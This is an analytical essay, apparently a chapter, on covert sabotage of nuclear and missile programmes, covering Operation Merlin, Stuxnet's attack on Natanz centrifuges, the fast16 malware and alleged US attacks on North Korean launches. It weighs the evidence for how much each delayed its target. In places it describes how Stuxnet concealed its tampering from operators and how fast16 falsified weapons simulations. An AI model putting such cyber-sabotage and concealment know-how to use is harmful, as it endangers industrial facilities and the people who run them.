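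Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025) has a fuller version of Zarif's words, in which he said that his colleagues had managed to detect the explosives. If they had, he was instead describing a failed attempt, perhaps one that had never become public. Iran International notes that the date is unclear. Zarif gave no details, and the interviewer didn't ask for any.

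Iranian and Israeli accounts agree that Israel hid explosives in centrifuge equipment, so there is better evidence for this method than for most. But they don't show that Zarif and the Israeli programme were describing the same platform, or that all the damage at Natanz in 2021 came from a booby-trapped base.

An Iranian allegation about missiles has much less support. In August 2023 Iran said it had foiled a Mossad plan to sell it faulty components that would make its ballistic missiles explode. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, a deputy defence minister said the agents had tried to plant an "explosive and undetectable circuit" that would go off at a set time. State television showed what it said were the parts, which Associated Press' *Iran accuses Israel of supplying potentially exploding parts for ballistic missile program* describes as low-price "connectors". Israel declined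 to comment, and all the public evidence comes from Iranian officials and state media. Even if the claim is true, the parts destroyed no missiles, and any delay came from finding and replacing them.

### The Farewell operation and the pipeline story

The United States had tried something similar on a larger scale against the Soviet Union. In 1981 France told the Americans about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. He had handed over thousands of documents about a Soviet effort to steal Western technology. The documents showed what the Soviets still wanted, and Gus Weiss, an official at the National Security Council, proposed letting them have altered versions. He later wrote, in a journal published by the CIA, that faulty computer chips, turbines and factory plans reached Soviet users. There is good evidence for Vetrov's documents, but the damage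 is harder to confirm because Weiss was describing the success of his own idea.

The most famous claim about the operation is that doctored control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. It comes mainly from a memoir that Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, published in 2004. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. A retired KGB officer from the region recalled only a smaller pipeline accident that year, which he blamed on poor construction. No Soviet record or published satellite or seismic data has confirmed Reed's account. The wider operation probably took place, but the explosion is too doubtful to use as an example of what tampering can achieve.

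### Operation Merlin

In Operation Merlin, the CIA tried to waste the time of Iran's weapon designers by giving them false drawings of a fire set, the device that sets off a nuclear warhead. The operation is unusually well documented because the US government prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, for revealing it to the journalist James Risen. Officers and scientists testified at the trial in 2015, as did "Merlin", the name used in court for the Russian engineer who delivered the drawings.

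The preparations began in the summer of 1996 and took about three and a half years. The blog emptywheel, which is critical of the prosecution, reconstructs them from the testimony in *The Jeffrey Sterling Trial*. Scientists at a national laboratory spent nine months reproducing a Russian fire set with help from a second Russian engineer, then eight months adding flaws and testing them. Another team of American experts tried to find the flaws and make the design work. Official approval, including export clearance, then took more than a year.

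The CIA openly left some parts out of the drawings so that the Iranians would have to contact Merlin and pay for the rest. It also hid dozens of errors in them, which were supposed to keep the Iranians busy for years on a device that would never work. People who later argued about the operation often confused the omissions with the errors.

Merlin delivered the drawings in Vienna in February 2000. Associated Press' *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that he struggled to find Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency and got no answer at the door. He put the envelope in a mailbox and covered it with a newspaper. He had replaced the American contact address the CIA gave him with an email address, because he thought the original would look suspicious. The Iranians never replied, though Merlin said that he and senior CIA officials considered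 the mission a success.

#### Did anyone notice the flaws?

Risen's book *State of War* (2006) gives a much less flattering account, in which Merlin quickly spotted a flaw and hinted at it in a letter to the Iranians. Merlin denied this under oath, testifying that he saw no flaws in the drawings, only "incomplete information" (quoted by emptywheel). Barakat (2015), an Associated Press reporter at the trial, also writes that the problem Merlin had noticed was the missing material. His denial is credible on this point, although he had good reason to distance himself from the book.

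The drawings may still have been unconvincing. Merlin testified that a real schematic would be a hundred times more complicated. The drawings were supposed to come from a Russian laboratory, but the parts list was in English, and a government scientist admitted that he had never seen that on a Russian schematic. According to emptywheel's *Merlin*, a 1998 CIA cable shows that both Russian engineers had also questioned some "minor details". The CIA chose not to change anything unless a serious discrepancy arose. No public evidence shows whether Iranian engineers studied the drawings or what they thought of them.

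#### Did the drawings help Iran?

Risen suggested that the operation may have advanced Iran's programme. The CIA strongly disputed this, The Columbian reports. The test by the second American team supports both sides. Its experts found only a quarter of the planted errors, which suggests that the flaws were well hidden. But according to the cable that emptywheel quotes, the team also got a version of the fire set working in a laboratory after three months of intense effort (a witness said five) and some repairs. The CIA had originally planned to use the design only if such a team certified that nobody could make it work.

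According to the cable, a laboratory version is still a long way from a component that works in a weapon. Iranian engineers would probably also have needed much longer than the Americans, who were experienced specialists looking for errors. But the CIA chose a Russian design because Iran was recruiting Russian scientists, one of whom might have been able to correct the drawings. The risk Risen described was therefore real, though nobody has shown that Iran gained anything.

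Evidence that the operation delayed Iran is also lacking. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, which left only about three years for the drawings to mislead anyone. According to emptywheel, the CIA was trying to approach Iran through Merlin again by March 2003, which suggests that it didn't consider the first delivery sufficient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015) defends the programme as carefully vetted and says it was also meant to gather intelligence. A reply from Iran would have provided some intelligence, but Iran never replied. The memorandum confirms that the CIA also used the programme against other countries, but doesn't name them or describe the results.

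Planted designs can also weaken the evidence that inspectors and diplomats rely on. After Merlin, inspectors who find a weapon drawing in Iran have to consider whether a foreign intelligence service put it there. An opinion article in Guernica cites a Bloomberg report that the International Atomic Energy Agency would probably carry out a review after the trial.

### How much the target learns

A false design has to be mostly true, because competent engineers would reject an obviously bad one. They are more likely to use a more accurate design, but they can also learn more from it. They may copy the sound parts and ignore the rest, or learn from an error once they find it. Leaving out essential information reduces this danger but also gives them less reason to spend years on the drawings.

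Engineers usually learn less from tampered parts than from false designs. A marble base packed with explosives reveals almost nothing about enrichment. A disabled pump may still show engineers what sort of pump to use, and they may be able to repair it, but the information is of little use if they already have working pumps. The risk of helping the programme is greater with rare, specialised equipment that its engineers couldn't otherwise examine.

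The middlemen can transfer far more knowledge than the faulty goods do. A dealer who supplied only defective equipment would soon lose his customers, so an informant in a smuggling network has to keep delivering things that work. Broad and Sanger write that the Tinners went on supplying Khan with precision manufacturing gear and helping to run a centrifuge plant in Malaysia as their cooperation with the CIA deepened. If they did, the CIA was tolerating some assistance to Libya in exchange for information and a chance to interfere. Libya's decision to give up its programme makes this look worthwhile, but the CIA couldn't have counted on that.

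The CIA also could not count on the family's loyalty. Albright and Rietz report that the Swiss judges traced 25.6 million Swiss francs in payments to the Tinners, of which 22.5 million came from Khan's chief assistant. The judges concluded that the family had helped the CIA mainly out of fear and a desire for money. Even after the trial, the Tinners were suspected of still holding secret designs for centrifuges and nuclear weapons.

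Protecting the Tinners also made it harder to trace what the network had sold. In 2007, under American pressure, the Swiss government ordered the secret destruction of about 900,000 files from the case, including weapon designs. Officials said this would keep the designs from terrorists. But the files might have helped inspectors find other customers, and a senior European diplomat told Broad and Sanger that the agency might "come to regret" being unable to study them further. Copies survived elsewhere, and all three Tinners eventually pleaded guilty. ISIS adds that the clumsy American intervention led to more disclosures and tipped Iran off about the sabotaged equipment.

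### Distrust as a delay

The usual reply is that discovery can also slow a programme, because buyers who learn that one part was sabotaged have reason to suspect every other part from the same dealers. Aghazadeh's staff had to check all their imported instruments because of one power supply. Iran International reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards suspended the use of communication devices and inspected them after the pager explosions, although the attack had been aimed at Hezbollah.

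The size of the delay depends on who does the checking. If a programme imports 2,000 parts a year and needs half a day to test each one, testing takes 1,000 working days, the work of about five full-time inspectors. A large programme could hire them and lose hardly any time, provided the parts arrive well before anyone needs them. The delay becomes serious if only a few senior engineers can recognise tampering, because they have to leave their own work to inspect parts. It also grows if the tests destroy scarce parts or the programme rejects a dealer it can't replace.

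Inspection also helps the target by catching ordinary defects, which are common in goods bought through smugglers, and by making the next attack harder. A state may also decide to make the parts itself. That can take years, but afterwards foreign dealers have fewer chances to cheat it.

The reply is fairly convincing for common industrial goods, because the buyer learns little from a doctored power supply and has to spend time and effort searching for others even if there are none. The reply is much weaker for weapon designs. Iran could ignore an unsolicited envelope of drawings and lose almost nothing, while a capable team that took them seriously might have learned something useful.

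## Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

The faulty power supply that destroyed 50 centrifuges at Natanz in 2006 had to pass through a smuggling network. Stuxnet did the same kind of damage with software. This worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, took over the equipment that controlled the pressure and speed of Iran's centrifuges. *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who helped decipher the worm, describes it as a digital version of the older practice of selling Iran doctored parts.

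The operation was reportedly code-named Olympic Games. On Zero Day's *About the Author* page, the journalist Kim Zetter attributes it to the United States and Israel, with help from Dutch intelligence. Langner says that David Sanger of the New York Times found perhaps five to ten high-ranking officials who were eager to boast about it. Their boasts are good evidence of who was responsible but much weaker evidence of how well the operation worked.

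### Getting into an isolated plant

The control computers at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in. Someone with access had to install the first version on a computer that engineers used to set up the plant's controllers, or bring in an infected file on a USB stick. The worm could spread from that file only if someone opened it with the right engineering software.

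A new version in 2009 could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks without that software. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that staff unknowingly carried it into the plant after using infected personal computers. They estimate that it could have taken months to get from a computer on the internet to the control system.

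Langner infers from the change that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant, or that outsiders they couldn't reach had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack. The new version could reach more machines, but the attackers had less control over where it spread. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts this kind of trade-off, which helped to expose the operation a year later.

### Raising the pressure, then changing the speed

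Both versions exploited the weakness of the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, based on a European design that Khan stole. According to Langner, Iran never managed to run its IR-1s reliably but could build them faster than they broke. It therefore designed the plant to tolerate failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its cascade, and engineers could replace it while the others kept running. Cutting off several centrifuges in the same stage made the gas pressure rise, so Iran added exhaust valves to release the excess gas.

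The first version attacked this protection system. It trapped gas inside parts of a cascade and kept the exhaust valves shut, so the pressure rose and put more strain on the rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges. Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* that the extra pressure harmed the enrichment process as well as the machines. The worm hid the attack by recording a short stretch of normal readings and replaying it to the control room until the attack ended.

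The 2009 version attacked the drives that turned the rotors instead of the pressure. About once a month, it either briefly ran the centrifuges well above their normal speed or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. An IR-1 vibrates at certain speeds below its normal one and can break each time it passes through them.

Langner found that this version hid the speed changes by suspending the normal control program, not by replaying recorded readings as many accounts claim. A screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the last figure from before the attack, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in ordinary operation. Albright and colleagues add that the worm switched off the warnings that should have alerted operators to a change of speed. Langner thinks that experienced staff could still have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding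 up, if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall.

### Why the attackers chose slow wear

The attackers could probably have destroyed far more. If the first version had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the worm monitored the machines and stopped the attack before that happened. The second version did not try to disable the protection system, although the attackers already had code that could do it. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily during the attack.

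Secrecy is one explanation for why Stuxnet raised the centrifuges' failure rate instead of destroying them all at once. Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily if a whole hall of machines had been wrecked, but they were used to replacing a few broken centrifuges at a time. Breakages were so ordinary that official photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 showed a control screen with several centrifuges marked as out of service. Extra failures could continue for months before anyone suspected sabotage, and they might also lead the engineers to blame themselves.

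The other explanation is that destroying all the running centrifuges would not have delayed Iran much longer than Stuxnet did. Langner estimates that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 ready to use. He argues that losing all the running machines at once would have set Iran back no more than two years, which is also his estimate of the delay Stuxnet caused. Pakistan was still able to build a bomb after losing 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981.

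The rate at which Iran installed centrifuges partly supports his ceiling for total destruction. From early 2008 to November 2009, Iran filled about 35 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, or roughly 260 machines a month. At that pace, replacing 4,000 would have taken about 15 months even without a reserve. But replacing 1,000 would have taken only about four months, so the installation rate doesn't support an estimate that Stuxnet caused a two-year delay.

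Langner infers the attackers' intentions from their code, and a result that disappointed them could easily be misread as all they had aimed for. The case for deliberate restraint is stronger for the first version, where the attackers took considerable trouble to avoid a catastrophe, than for the second, which was cruder and easier to notice. Langner suspects that by 2009 the attackers' priorities had changed and they cared less about being discovered.

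### How it was found

The first version of Stuxnet went unnoticed for years. Someone submitted a sample to a public malware-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company then understood what it was. Most software treated it as an ordinary project file for industrial controllers.

The second version exploited several flaws in Microsoft Windows that nobody had publicly reported, and used stolen digital certificates to look like legitimate software. Such flaws are rare and expensive, so finding several in one program suggested a wealthy or highly skilled attacker. Van Dine (2017) explains in *After Stuxnet* that contractors had carried infected laptops from Natanz to other clients, and the worm then spread to networks around the world. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found it in June 2010 and announced it the following month.

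Analysts then worked out the worm's purpose in public. The Council on Foreign Relations credits three main groups, at Symantec, Kaspersky Lab and Langner's firm. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011) point out in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* that the security industry had described the worm's components within months, so Iran could use other people's solutions. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed his group's findings.

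Iranian officials gave inconsistent accounts of the damage. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had arrived "one year and several months ago" but that his staff had stopped it before it harmed anything. Six days later Ahmadinejad admitted that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The cyber-conflict history *A Fierce Domain* calls this admission out of character for a government that normally revealed little about its nuclear work. The admission is evidence that the worm reached some centrifuges, but it doesn't help establish how many.

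### What the inspectors recorded

The best figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors reported on Natanz every three months. The inspectors counted cascades in three sections of the main plant, called modules A24, A26 and A28. Each module had room for 18 cascades. A cascade might be enriching uranium, spinning without gas, or standing idle.

Iran was already installing centrifuges in module A26 in early 2008. By June 2009 the module had 12 cascades enriching uranium and six spinning without uranium, but its decline began that summer. The table uses inspectors' counts compiled by Albright and colleagues, with 164 centrifuges per cascade. It counts a cascade as intact if Iran had installed it and not disconnected it.

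| Date | Intact cascades, whole plant | Cascades fed with uranium, whole plant | Centrifuges fed | Cascades fed in A26 | Cascades disconnected or idle in A26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 50–51 | 28 | 4,592 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 53 | 24 | 3,936 | 6 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 41 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | About 47 | 24 | 3,936 | 6 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 48–54 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 | 6 |

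The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in module A26, with a total of 1,804 centrifuges, and was emptying two more in A28. Albright and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 of these machines had broken and that Iran replaced them.

Farwell and Rohozinski report a 23 per cent fall in operating centrifuges between mid-2009 and mid-2010. That matches a drop from 30 cascades to 23, if all 18 cascades in A24 were enriching in June 2009, as they were in August. But all of the fall in A26, from 12 cascades to six, had happened by November 2009, before Iran disconnected anything. Iran had stopped feeding those cascades while they were still spinning, perhaps because its engineers had noticed problems and didn't know the cause.

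The recovery was fairly quick. In November 2010 inspectors reported that Iran was feeding uranium into about 1,000 more centrifuges than in August, which would bring the total to roughly 4,800, close to the level of June 2009. Later that month Iran stopped feeding the whole plant for about a week. It gave no reason, but it may have been dealing with a breakdown or removing the worm from its computers.

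Albright and colleagues found that monthly production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, even as Iran was disconnecting the damaged cascades, and then held steady for many months. The centrifuges still performed far below their design capacity. Between February and August 2010 Iran also needed more uranium feed per kilogram of product, so the cascades seem to have been working less efficiently.

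Over a longer period, the stock grew by much more than it fell in any dip. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. If those measurements were taken about five years apart, the stock grew by roughly 125 kg a month on average.

### How much of the damage was Stuxnet's?

IR-1s often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that the failure rate could reach 10 per cent a year. Iran had 36 cascades, or 5,904 centrifuges, spinning in November 2009, so it could expect to lose up to 590 a year, or about 150 in three months. If the 1,000 breakages all happened between the November and January inspections, they were nearly seven times the normal number. If they built up over six months, ordinary failures could account for about 300 of them. Either way,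 ordinary failures leave at least 700 unexplained.

The true number may have been higher. Iran could quickly replace broken machines in cascades that were still enriching, and inspectors who came every few months to count cascades would have missed this. The worm might also have damaged A24, although A24 showed no obvious trouble. But even twice as many breakages would not have exhausted Iran's supply of centrifuges. In May 2010 Iran had nearly 3,800 centrifuges in about 23 intact cascades that it wasn't feeding with uranium.

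The main alternative explanation is bad manufacturing, such as a faulty batch of parts that could have made the centrifuges in A26 weaker than those in A24. Albright and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because Iran built A26 second and should have learned from A24, and because weak machines would probably have failed sooner. They also found that the normal motor speed written into the worm's code matched the IR-1's almost exactly, so it is hard to believe that the worm had another target.

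Knowing the intended target doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the types of drive equipment that Stuxnet looked for, and the inspectors didn't know either. The periods of excessive speed may have ended before the rotors reached their breaking point. Other safety systems may have emptied the gas from the cascades in time. Langner is more confident about the worm's design but concedes that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected and that the 2009 problems could have had a different cause.

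Stuxnet is the most likely cause of most of the unusual breakage. Its target matches Natanz, the timing fits Salehi's statement, and Ahmadinejad admitted some damage. The early decline in A26 is harder to attribute. It had begun by August 2009, which left little time for a worm released that year to reach the plant, so ordinary faults or the older version of the worm may have started it.

### Rival estimates of the delay

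Analysts looking at much the same evidence have reached very different conclusions about how far the worm set Iran back.

In December 2010, Albright and colleagues published a preliminary assessment of Stuxnet based on the cascade counts and published studies of the code. They judged that it had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but that it may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and slow the plant while staying hidden. They did not estimate the length of the delay.

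The political scientist Jon Lindsay relied on the inspectors' reports and studies by Albright's institute, supplemented by press accounts. He concluded, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, that Stuxnet "at best" produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He argues more broadly that such attacks are so complex to prepare that strong states have an advantage and defenders are better off than many people assume.

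In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) compared public claims about the damage with the inspectors' data and found the evidence "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may have helped Iran overall, in part because the worm revealed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that she also pointed out that the number of centrifuges and the enrichment levels rose after the worm's discovery. Intelligence agencies objected that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

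| Source | Main evidence | Verdict on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues | Cascade counts and the worm's code | Possibly a temporary setback, of no stated length |
| Langner | The code and the design of the plant | About two years |
| Lindsay | Inspectors' reports, studies by Albright's institute and press accounts | At best a temporary slow-down |
| Barzashka | Inspectors' data and public claims about the damage | Inconclusive, with a possible net gain for Iran |

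Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Counts of broken or disconnected centrifuges show a clear setback in early 2010, but uranium output rose in the same months because Iran kept its better cascades running and got more out of them while it repaired the others. Neither measure gives the delay directly, because the delay depends on how much Iran would have produced without the worm.

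From June 2009 to November 2010 the plant fed about 25 cascades on average, compared with 30 at the start. Over those 17 months it lost roughly a sixth of its capacity, or a little under three months' production. This estimate assumes that Iran would otherwise have kept 30 cascades running, that every cascade was equally productive, and that Stuxnet caused the whole shortfall.

The first assumption is probably too cautious, since Iran was expanding the plant. If Iran would otherwise have fed all 36 cascades in A24 and A26 throughout, the loss is about five months. The loss would be about nine months even if all 54 cascades in the three modules had been enriching from June 2009, which was impossible because Iran hadn't finished installing them.

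Stuxnet could have caused a two-year delay only through effects that these counts leave out. The first version may have damaged centrifuges in 2007 and 2008, or worn machines may have failed later. Van Dine writes that investigating the breakages delayed plans to enlarge the plant, and that Iran shut down cascades for months at a time. These shutdowns limited the damage, because the worm couldn't harm a centrifuge that wasn't running, but they also reduced production. If fear of further failures held back the expansion for a long time, a delay of more than a year is possible. But A28 also stood unused throughout the year covered by the table, and Langner thinks that Iran was in no hurry to build up its stock. Iran may therefore have chosen to leave some of this capacity idle even without Stuxnet.

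The growth in Iran's stock up to 2013 doesn't settle the question either. At 125 kg a month, a three-month delay would have left Iran with about 375 kg less, which is under 5 per cent of the final stock. The nearly tenfold increase is compatible with no delay or with a delay of several months, but it is strong evidence against any claim that Stuxnet crippled the programme.

Barzashka is right that the public evidence of damage is weaker than early headlines suggested. Her claim that the attack was a net benefit to Iran is harder to accept. Production rose after Stuxnet was discovered, but it had been rising before, and Iran was already adding centrifuges. She would need to show that Iran expanded faster because of the attack, or that the weaknesses Iran fixed would have set it back more if they had stayed hidden. The intelligence agencies' reply is no better supported, because they published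 no figures with it.

The most reasonable estimate of the gross delay to enrichment seems to be about three to six months, or possibly longer if the worm held back the plant's expansion. The net delay to a bomb may have been zero, because Iran wasn't then trying to turn its uranium into weapon-grade material. Slayton (2016), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, weighed the costs and value of Stuxnet to both sides and concluded that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. Stuxnet's designers had to understand the plant's pipes, valves and motors as well as its computers, and any change Iran made to the layout could have spoiled years of preparation.

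### An older worm aimed at weapon design

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, a sabotage program whose oldest parts seem to date from about 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the program altered the results of high-precision calculations and spread through a network, so that every computer in a facility would give the same wrong answer. Repeating a calculation on another computer there would therefore not have revealed the error.

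Symantec's *Fast16*, a report from the following month, found that the program interfered with two commercial packages that engineers use to simulate explosions and other violent impacts. It falsified the pressures that the software reported, but only when simulated high explosives were compressing a very dense material, almost certainly uranium in the core of a nuclear weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security advised Symantec on the weapons physics.

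SentinelOne and Symantec both date fast16 to around 2005. SentinelOne places it five years before Stuxnet and Symantec about two, probably because SentinelOne counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010 and Symantec to its first known activity in 2007. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran as the likely target. That is plausible, but if Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, fast16 may have reached scientists who were still doing some of the work, or arrived too late to delay much.

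Somebody seems to have run the altered software for a long time. The program could tamper with up to ten versions of the two packages, which suggests that its makers kept up with the target's updates over several years. They also seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests they did so because the users had noticed strange results and gone back to software they trusted.

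Symantec thinks that fast16 "would likely have delayed and disrupted" the construction of a weapon, but it doesn't estimate by how much. False results could have led designers to reject a design that worked or to build one that didn't. An expert might also have found the results inconsistent and checked them by experiment or with another program. Inspectors had no cascades to count, so any estimate of the delay would have to come from the scientists' own records.

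## Making engineers doubt their own work

fast16 falsified weapon designers' calculations. The designers may have blamed their software for the strange results, but they could as easily have blamed their design or each other. Undetected sabotage can therefore slow a programme in a second way, by convincing a government that its engineers are worse than they are. The government may then dismiss capable staff, stop work while it investigates, or decide that the project isn't worth the cost.

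Rovner and colleagues point out that unexplained failures lead coworkers to question each other's competence and loyalty. Doubts about competence make the goal look harder to reach, but a leader who suspects disloyalty and blames spies can still believe that the project will work once he has caught them.

### A model of hidden sabotage and sanctions

In the working paper *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) use game theory to ask whether an attack can help coerce a government that doesn't know about it. They conclude that public sanctions can convey the demand, while hidden sabotage makes refusing it look less worthwhile.

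In the model, one state threatens another with sanctions unless it abandons a programme. The programme's true chance of success is *b*, but the target has only an estimate, θ, based on how well the work seems to be going. Without an attack, θ equals *b*. A hidden attack lowers θ to *b*/(1 + γ), where γ is the strength of the distortion. If γ is 1, a programme with a 60 per cent chance of success appears to have a 30 per cent chance. Vićić and colleagues assume that the attack does no physical damage so that they can study the effect of doubt alone.

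The target doesn't know whether its rival can carry out such attacks. It assigns probability *p* to the rival being unable to attack or finding an attack not worthwhile, and probability 1 − *p* to the rival attacking. It therefore estimates the true chance of success as θ[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ)]. The target values success at *V* and would lose *S* from sanctions. It gives up when its estimate multiplied by *V* is at most *S*, which happens when θ ≤ *S* / (*V*[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + γ)]).

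Suppose sanctions would do the target harm equal to 30 per cent of the value of success (*S*/*V* = 0.3) and γ is 1. The table gives the highest true chance of success at which the target would still give up.

| Target's belief that its rival cannot attack | If attacked | If not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (no attacks possible) | Not applicable | 0.30 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| *p* = 0.1 | About 0.32 | About 0.16 |
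| *p* = 0 (attack certain) | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At even odds, a hidden attack ends a programme with a 35 per cent chance of success that would have survived sanctions alone. But if the rival does not attack, a programme with a 25 per cent chance survives, because its government suspects that sabotage explains the poor results. Sanctions would have ended that programme in a world without such attacks. When *p* falls to 0.1, an attack raises the threshold by less than two percentage points, while suspicion lowers it by 14 points for programmes that nobody attacks.

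A state with a reputation for sabotage can therefore find it hard to stop. Once the target is sure it is under attack, continuing the attacks only keeps the threshold at 0.30, where it would have been if such attacks had never existed, while stopping would let it drop to 0.15. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states with these capabilities should keep them secret, although they may want to advertise them as a deterrent, and that states without them shouldn't pretend to have them.

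In this model a hidden attack has the same effect as raising the cost of sanctions, by a third at even odds and by about 5 per cent at *p* = 0.1. It therefore achieves little against a government that wants the weapon so much that sanctions hardly matter. If *S*/*V* were only 0.03, an attack at even odds would raise the threshold from 3 to 4 per cent. Vićić and colleagues suggest that the method may be especially useful when the target values its programme very highly, but under their formula this would be true only if the distortion were very strong and the target were almost certain that nobody could attack it.

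#### Two errors in the draft

Vićić and colleagues reverse an inequality in one passage, where they write that the threshold for unattacked programmes rises when attacks become possible. Under the formula it falls, from 0.30 to 0.20 in the example. This is probably a slip, because their conclusion that states unable to attack are worse off agrees with the formula.

The other error, which affects the numbers, is that the target's best guess weights the two possibilities by *p* and 1 − *p* whatever signal it has seen. Attacks make low signals more common, so a low signal should make the target more suspicious. If every value of *b* is equally likely and γ is 1, any given signal below 0.5 is twice as likely under attack, so even odds become two to one in favour of an attack. The thresholds at *p* = 0.5 then fall to 0.36 for an attacked programme and 0.18 for one left alone. At *p* = 0.1 they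 are about 0.31 and 0.15. Hidden attacks still work against a target that doesn't expect them, but in this example the gain at even odds shrinks from ten percentage points to six.

### Iran before and after 2010

Stuxnet comes closer to meeting the model's assumptions than any other well-documented operation. One participant said anonymously that the operation was meant to make the Iranians blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, and that the failures did make them "feel they were stupid". Vićić and colleagues report that Iran shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired nuclear scientists without knowing what was wrong.

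The inspectors' cascade counts support the claim about shutdowns, but the evidence for the dismissals is much weaker. Vićić and colleagues rely on a 2012 account by David Sanger, who had talked to officials proud of the operation, and they give no names, numbers or dates. Managers may well have lost their jobs over months of unexplained breakages, but there is no way to estimate how long any dismissals delayed Iran.

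It is even harder to show that doubt made Iran more willing to bargain. Vićić and colleagues point out that Iran held secret talks with the Obama administration in the years after the operation began, which eventually led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. They accept that nobody can know what would have happened without Stuxnet. But Iran went on installing centrifuges through most of 2009, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the worst of the breakages, so the country's leaders can't have lost all faith in their engineers. Iran's leaders also had some reason to suspect foreign interference, because investigators had found signs of tampering in the power supply that failed in 2006.

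The timing also fits the model poorly. Iran made its main concessions after Stuxnet was discovered, when, according to the model, it should have blamed sabotage for its earlier failures and become more confident. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had gained their own momentum by then. That is possible, but the model doesn't include momentum, and the much heavier sanctions of those years could explain the concessions without any loss of confidence.

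Iran did become quicker to suspect sabotage. It immediately blamed Israel for a fire at Natanz in 2020. Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied that "not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us". After another attack there in 2021, Zarif, then foreign minister, told Iranian lawmakers that the attack would strengthen Iran's position in talks with the United States. Vićić and colleagues contrast this defiance with the self-blame of the Stuxnet years. But an explosion is a poor test of their theory, because engineers are less likely to blame it on their own incompetence. A better test would be a hidden attack on a government that already knew about Stuxnet, such as the one the United States allegedly attempted in North Korea.

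### The alleged attacks on North Korean missiles

In early 2014 President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic strikes against North Korea's missile programme, aiming to ruin test launches in their opening seconds, according to The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). American officers call such methods "left of launch" because they take effect before or just as a missile takes off. The newspaper also reported that President George W. Bush had earlier expanded efforts to plant defective parts in North Korea's supply chain. Supporters of the newer attacks believed they had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten American cities with nuclear missiles.

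The report relied on interviews with officials and on public military documents, which are fairly good evidence that the United States wanted to interfere with the launches. It is much less clear whether it succeeded. The newspaper agreed to withhold details of the methods so that North Korea couldn't learn how to defeat them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

The main evidence of success is the record of the Musudan, a missile that might have been able to reach the American base on Guam. North Korea based it on the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile from the 1960s. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists these launches, all in 2016:

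| Date | Missiles launched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 1 | Failed |
| 27 April | 1 | Failed |
| 28 April | 1 | Failed |
| 30 May | 1 | Exploded shortly after launch |
| 21 June | 2 | One broke up after about 150 km; the other flew 400 km |
| October, on two dates | 2 | Both failed, but may not have been Musudans |

The Musudan's widely quoted failure rate of 88 per cent is based on seven failures in eight launches. If the two October missiles were of another type, as some analysts thought at the time, the Musudan failed in five launches out of six.

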